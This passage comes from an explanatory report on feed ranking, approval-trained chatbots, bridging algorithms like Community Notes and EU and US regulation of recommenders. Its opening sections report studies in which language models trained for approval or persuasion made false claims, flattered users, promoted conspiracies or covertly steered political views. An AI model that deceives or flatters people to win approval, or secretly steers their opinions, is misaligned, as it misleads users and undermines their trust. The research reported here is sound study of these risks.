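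The simulated audience could not check such a claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers can look at the product, return it and complain. They also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain therefore carried over to humans, but the test didn't measure whether people would punish a false claim once they found out.

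The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they gave the simulated people an age, income and education instead of a life story, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training for approval can make messages less honest, but weak evidence of how often this happens or how large the effect is.

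### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a related trade-off with real people. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale and checked more than 466,000 factual claims.

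Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The researchers also built something like a recommender for replies. At each turn, one model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open models, this made replies 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's training had a larger effect. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The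 March version may be the same as GG, which OpenAI also released in late March.

Inaccuracy again looks more like a by-product of persuasiveness than its cause. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims. When told to use facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims in a conversation, and a model that has to supply that many may run short of true ones. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, since training open models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate and no less persuasive.

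*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models permitted to lie could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked them, so a developer that trained on those ratings would reward the misleading conversations.

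### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which they may rarely do otherwise. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

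Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert instruction had few chances to work. The researchers had chosen an issue related to jobs and money and had added economic news to the app, but the chatbot still raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise the subject were no more persuaded. A passing mention of about 54 words is probably much less persuasive than a full argument.

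Compared with the control group, users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This result fits with a wider puzzle about AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that leading models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

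Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade, so a company that tried harder might have a larger effect. They also studied only one issue, on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Their finding suggests that rewarding approval gives some protection against political steering, because users dislike being steered and may leave. Rewarding approval doesn't protect against flattery, which made users of HH more likely to return.

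### Where the comparison with feeds holds and where it fails

OpenAI's mistake with HH is common in recommender feeds. The company treated users' quick reactions as a measure of whether the model benefited them, and its A/B test counted the same kind of reaction, so the test couldn't reveal the problem.

The harm differs from that of feeds, however. A feed that rewards replies can end up promoting posts that infuriate people, because an angry reply still counts. A thumbs-up records approval, so training on it rewards a chatbot for agreeing with its user. Models that write for a crowd are closer to feeds, as the attacks on opponents in El and Zou's election task suggest. A thumbs-up is also closer to a stated preference than a click is, so asking people what they like doesn't by itself solve the problem.

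Interference should be less of a problem in A/B tests of chatbots than in tests of feeds, because one person's chatbot hardly affects another person's conversation. The HH test failed because of its metric, and measuring sycophancy among the same users in the same week might have caught the problem. Interference becomes a problem again when a company trains on ratings, because users who rate responses then help shape the model that everyone gets.

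Chatbots are also easier to correct. OpenAI withdrew HH in about a day, whereas a platform that changes its ranking has to wait for millions of writers to drop habits they learned under the old one. But a chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, so it rarely attracts the public corrections that a misleading post can. The politically trained model in Williams and colleagues' experiment agreed with people of opposing views, each of whom saw only their own conversation. If widely used chatbots did this, people on both sides could become more certain without hearing the other side's case. Many users exposed HH's flattery by comparing their conversations in public, but they might not compare answers that merely confirmed their politics.

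## Ranking for something other than engagement

A platform that stops ranking posts by predicted engagement needs another way to order them. It can ask users about posts, score posts for quality, or look for posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Each method needs information that clicks don't provide.

### Surveys, quality scores and user controls

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, most of them from large platforms. It concludes that ranking by predicted engagement retains users, but that adding other signals can retain even more.

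In an item-level survey, a platform asks users about a single post, for example "Is this post worth your time?" The platform surveys only a small fraction of users, so it trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It can then add this prediction to its ranking formula, alongside its predictions of likes and replies. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys.

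The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves and a feed shows only the 10% of posts with the best predictions, about 36% of those posts will still be worse than average. Even rough predictions can help, though. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

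Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Several participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, which may be why one YouTube survey offered "not good" followed by four levels of praise, the highest being "absolutely outstanding".

A quality score is the same for every viewer of a post. Paid raters or a classifier might score a post for clickbait, toxicity or copied material. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Many participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores, so a ranking that uses both has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

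These scores may explain why chronological feeds sometimes look worse than ranked ones. The share of "marginally abusive" content was about 8% higher for Twitter users in a long-running chronological group than for users with the ranked feed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Twitter's ranking included quality measures as well as predicted engagement.

User controls, such as a "see less like this" button, give clear information, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any control besides following accounts. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

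The few people who do use controls can still improve everyone's feed. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the small X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. "Viral inflammatory content" became 8–10% less common, and users' ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%.

Platforms would find it much harder to optimise for overall satisfaction or well-being. After Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions", a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Most ranking changes are much smaller, so a company can't expect to use a well-being survey to decide which ones to launch.

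### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, is the best-known use of bridging-based ranking, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Users write short notes and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if its software finds support for it across political lines.

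The software predicts each rating with a formula that *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper named after the system's original title, introduced:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- **μ, the general term,** reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful overall.
- **iᵤ, the rater term,** is higher for a person who is generous with "helpful" ratings.
- **iₙ, the note term,** is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain.
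- **fᵤ × fₙ, the viewpoint match,** multiplies a number for the rater's viewpoint by one for the note's. It is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. People who tend to rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers, even though nobody labels them left-wing or right-wing. X shows a note if its note term is at least 0.40.

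Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" one as 0. The general term is 0.3, every rater term is 0, and the viewpoint number is 1 for left-leaning raters and −1 for right-leaning ones.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Note term | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
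| Note A | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 91% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Note B | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.0 for left-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1 for right-leaning ones, which matches how they voted. Most of its support comes from the viewpoint match, so its note term is too low for X to show it. Note B gets 0.8 from both sides, so viewpoint explains none of its support and X shows it, although a simple vote would have put note A first.

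Unlike this example, the real system includes a penalty that pulls every note term towards zero, much as if each note began with about nine ratings against it, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). If note B's raters were evenly split between the two sides, its term would be about 0.34 after 20 ratings and would reach 0.40 only after 36. The penalty keeps X from publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated votes.

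Outsiders can check the results because X publishes the code and the ratings. When *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm, 99.7% of the notes got the same status as on X. Nobody outside the company can do this for X's main feed.

Community Notes ranks notes rather than posts, but the same idea could help rank a feed. A 2020 internal Facebook study of comments found that content with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher in quality than content with a one-sided audience, and that people engaged less with bullying comments. Since a platform already records who engages with what, it could use audience diversity as a ranking signal without asking users anything.

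### The "Prosocial Media" proposal

*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes building both the feed and its business model around agreement. The proposal draws on the Hutchins Commission, whose 1947 report set standards for the American press. According to the paper's summary, the commission treated news as what a diverse society can agree on and asked the press to represent divisive opinions in a balanced way.

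In this design, users belong to many communities, either by joining them openly or by sharing attitudes with their members. The feed would favour posts that bridge the divisions within each community and posts that balance them by giving every side a fair share of attention.

Labels would show which communities accept a post and which are divided over it. Weyl and colleagues argue that people need to share beliefs and also know that others hold them. Strangers from around the world may all speak English, but they will not use it with each other until they know the others speak it too. Users of current feeds can't see who else has accepted a post, so they may mistake the opinion of a narrow group for general agreement. The labels are meant to restore shared meaning, which reordering posts might not do.

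People and communities would pay subscriptions, or accept targeted adverts instead, to give more weight to the content they value. A nurses' union might pay for its members to see more posts that both hospital and community nurses find useful. People who write such posts would earn money or a larger audience.

This would give platforms a commercial reason to promote agreement, but richer communities could buy more influence. Weyl and colleagues would subsidise underserved communities, so somebody would have to decide which ones qualify. People might also dislike having software assign them to a community, or dismiss a post when its label links it to a rival group. The paper describes a design, so experiments would have to test whether the labels improve understanding.

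### Gaming, bias, blandness and lost use

People will try to exploit any ranking target that brings them attention. Twitter users have promoted their own causes by reporting posts they disliked. Some platforms now limit how much reports count, or give less weight to reports from users they don't trust. Surveys are harder to exploit because the platform chooses at random whom to ask.

Bridging can also be manipulated. In the example above, five accounts could rate other notes as right-leaning users would, then approve note A. That would raise its support on the right to 6 of 15, or 40%, and its note term to 0.40, enough for X to publish it if there were no penalty. The smaller side is easier to infiltrate. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a paper on such manipulation, lists further defences at X, including detecting groups of accounts that rate notes together and waiting for more ratings before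 confirming a note's status.

Engagement is also easy to exploit. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn a lot of engagement. An alternative therefore only has to be harder to exploit than engagement.

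A second objection is that someone has to decide what counts as good. Even when users judge this through surveys, the company writes the questions. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers it can use to justify a more controversial change. Publishing the questions and the results would make this harder to hide.

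Bridging leaves more of the judgement to users, though the software still has to define disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's official code represents each viewpoint with a single number. If people disagree about religion as well as politics, one number can't capture both, so a note could win support from left and right while most members of a small religious group reject it. A company that ranks by engagement also makes a judgement about what people should see when it decides how much weight to give a reply.

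Bridging could also make a feed bland by hiding true but unpopular claims. On Community Notes, *Needs More Ratings* counted 529,847 notes, about one in six, that passed every other core requirement but were held back because their note term was below 0.40. These may include both accurate notes that one side refuses to accept and poor notes that the rule was right to hide.

The evidence from feeds is more encouraging. The bridging rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge didn't significantly worsen people's experience, and people with the diversified Bluesky feed enjoyed the platform more than those with the engagement-based one. Neither experiment measured whether important minority views disappeared. A platform can reduce the risk of losing them by making approval from both sides one term in the ranking score, instead of requiring it before anything appears, as Community Notes does.

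Companies also worry that people will use the platform less. Cunningham and colleagues collected these results from chronological or partly chronological feeds:

| Platform | Period | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, earlier test | 10 days | Time spent fell 3% and was still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell 20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell 10% |
| Twitter, group started in 2016 | Several years | Users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day |

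A company that depends on advertising would not willingly accept such losses. But a chronological feed discards all predictions of what a person will like, while surveys and quality scores can be added to those predictions. Facebook and YouTube found that ranking with quality measures reduced use at first but increased it later. Several platforms at the workshop also said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The threat to revenue is therefore a good reason not to abandon prediction altogether, but a much weaker reason not to change what the platform predicts.

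### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't ban engagement-based ranking. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act also require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, and Article 28 requires platforms to protect minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) notes that official guidelines on Article 28 include adapting recommenders so that minors see less harmful content.

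In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the rules on systemic risk, provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission suggested adding screen-time breaks, switching off infinite scroll over time and changing the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

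In July the Commission issued similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, which could be fined up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU*. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists personalised recommendation among the features at issue.

A further case against TikTok, announced on 6 November, concerns the ranking itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before. The Commission objects that the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. Its investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and chose ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

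The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. It also found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, so a platform can offer a control and still leave users with little power over their feeds. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

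All these findings are preliminary. The companies can contest the evidence, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their annual worldwide revenue if it confirms the breaches.

The dispute over TikTok has also raised an ethical problem with A/B testing. Martin describes an internal TikTok review of the death of a 16-year-old, who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. But a company that uses a control group to measure a safety feature leaves those users without it for as long as the test runs.

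In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that their TikTok investigation had inspired this provision. The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

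### US trials and state laws

In the United States, the main pressure has come from lawsuits. On 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury decided Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

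The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and both companies appealed in July. In August, a judge in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

Meta settled the Oakland trial for a far larger payment and also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). No jury decided whether the states were right about the design of the feeds, so the settlement sets no legal precedent for other platforms.

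Two state laws from 2024, New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, also restrict feeds selected using data about a minor, unless a parent consents. The obvious substitute is a chronological feed of followed accounts. It would probably reduce the time teenagers spend on a platform, but it could show them more low-quality posts unless the platform kept its filters.

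### Rules on addiction, rules on divisive content and free speech

These cases and state laws are mostly about compulsive use, mental health and the protection of minors, and they don't require feeds to contain less political hostility. A rule that solves one problem may do nothing about the other, because a feed can keep a teenager awake with football clips, and an adult can spend only ten minutes a day on a feed full of insults. The Digital Services Act lists harm to civic discourse and elections among the systemic risks that large platforms must assess, but the Commission's 2026 findings on addictive design and "rabbit holes" concern users' health.

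Rules against divisive content would face a stronger free-speech objection. A post that accuses ministers of corruption may be divisive, true and important. A government that could penalise platforms for promoting such posts would have power over criticism of itself, even if it never ordered any deletions. PPC Land reports that the US government already accuses the EU of censorship over its platform rules and has threatened tariffs.

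The objection is weaker against rules on autoplay or infinite scroll, which apply regardless of a video's content. The TikTok case falls somewhere in between. The Commission has singled out lawful videos by their subject, though it isn't asking TikTok to remove them. A regulator that can do this to videos about sadness could later try to do it to videos about politics.

US law may protect some ways of ranking posts more than others. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices in selecting and ordering posts under its own content standards. It left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave. A state might therefore find it easier to restrict ranking by viewing time than to make a platform promote bridging posts, because the second rule would require the platform to favour certain speech.

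A law can avoid much of this problem by giving users a choice of feeds, as Article 38 does. But research on Twitter in 2022 found that only 1–10% of users opted out of the ranked feed, so such a law would leave most people with the feed they already have unless the alternative is the default.
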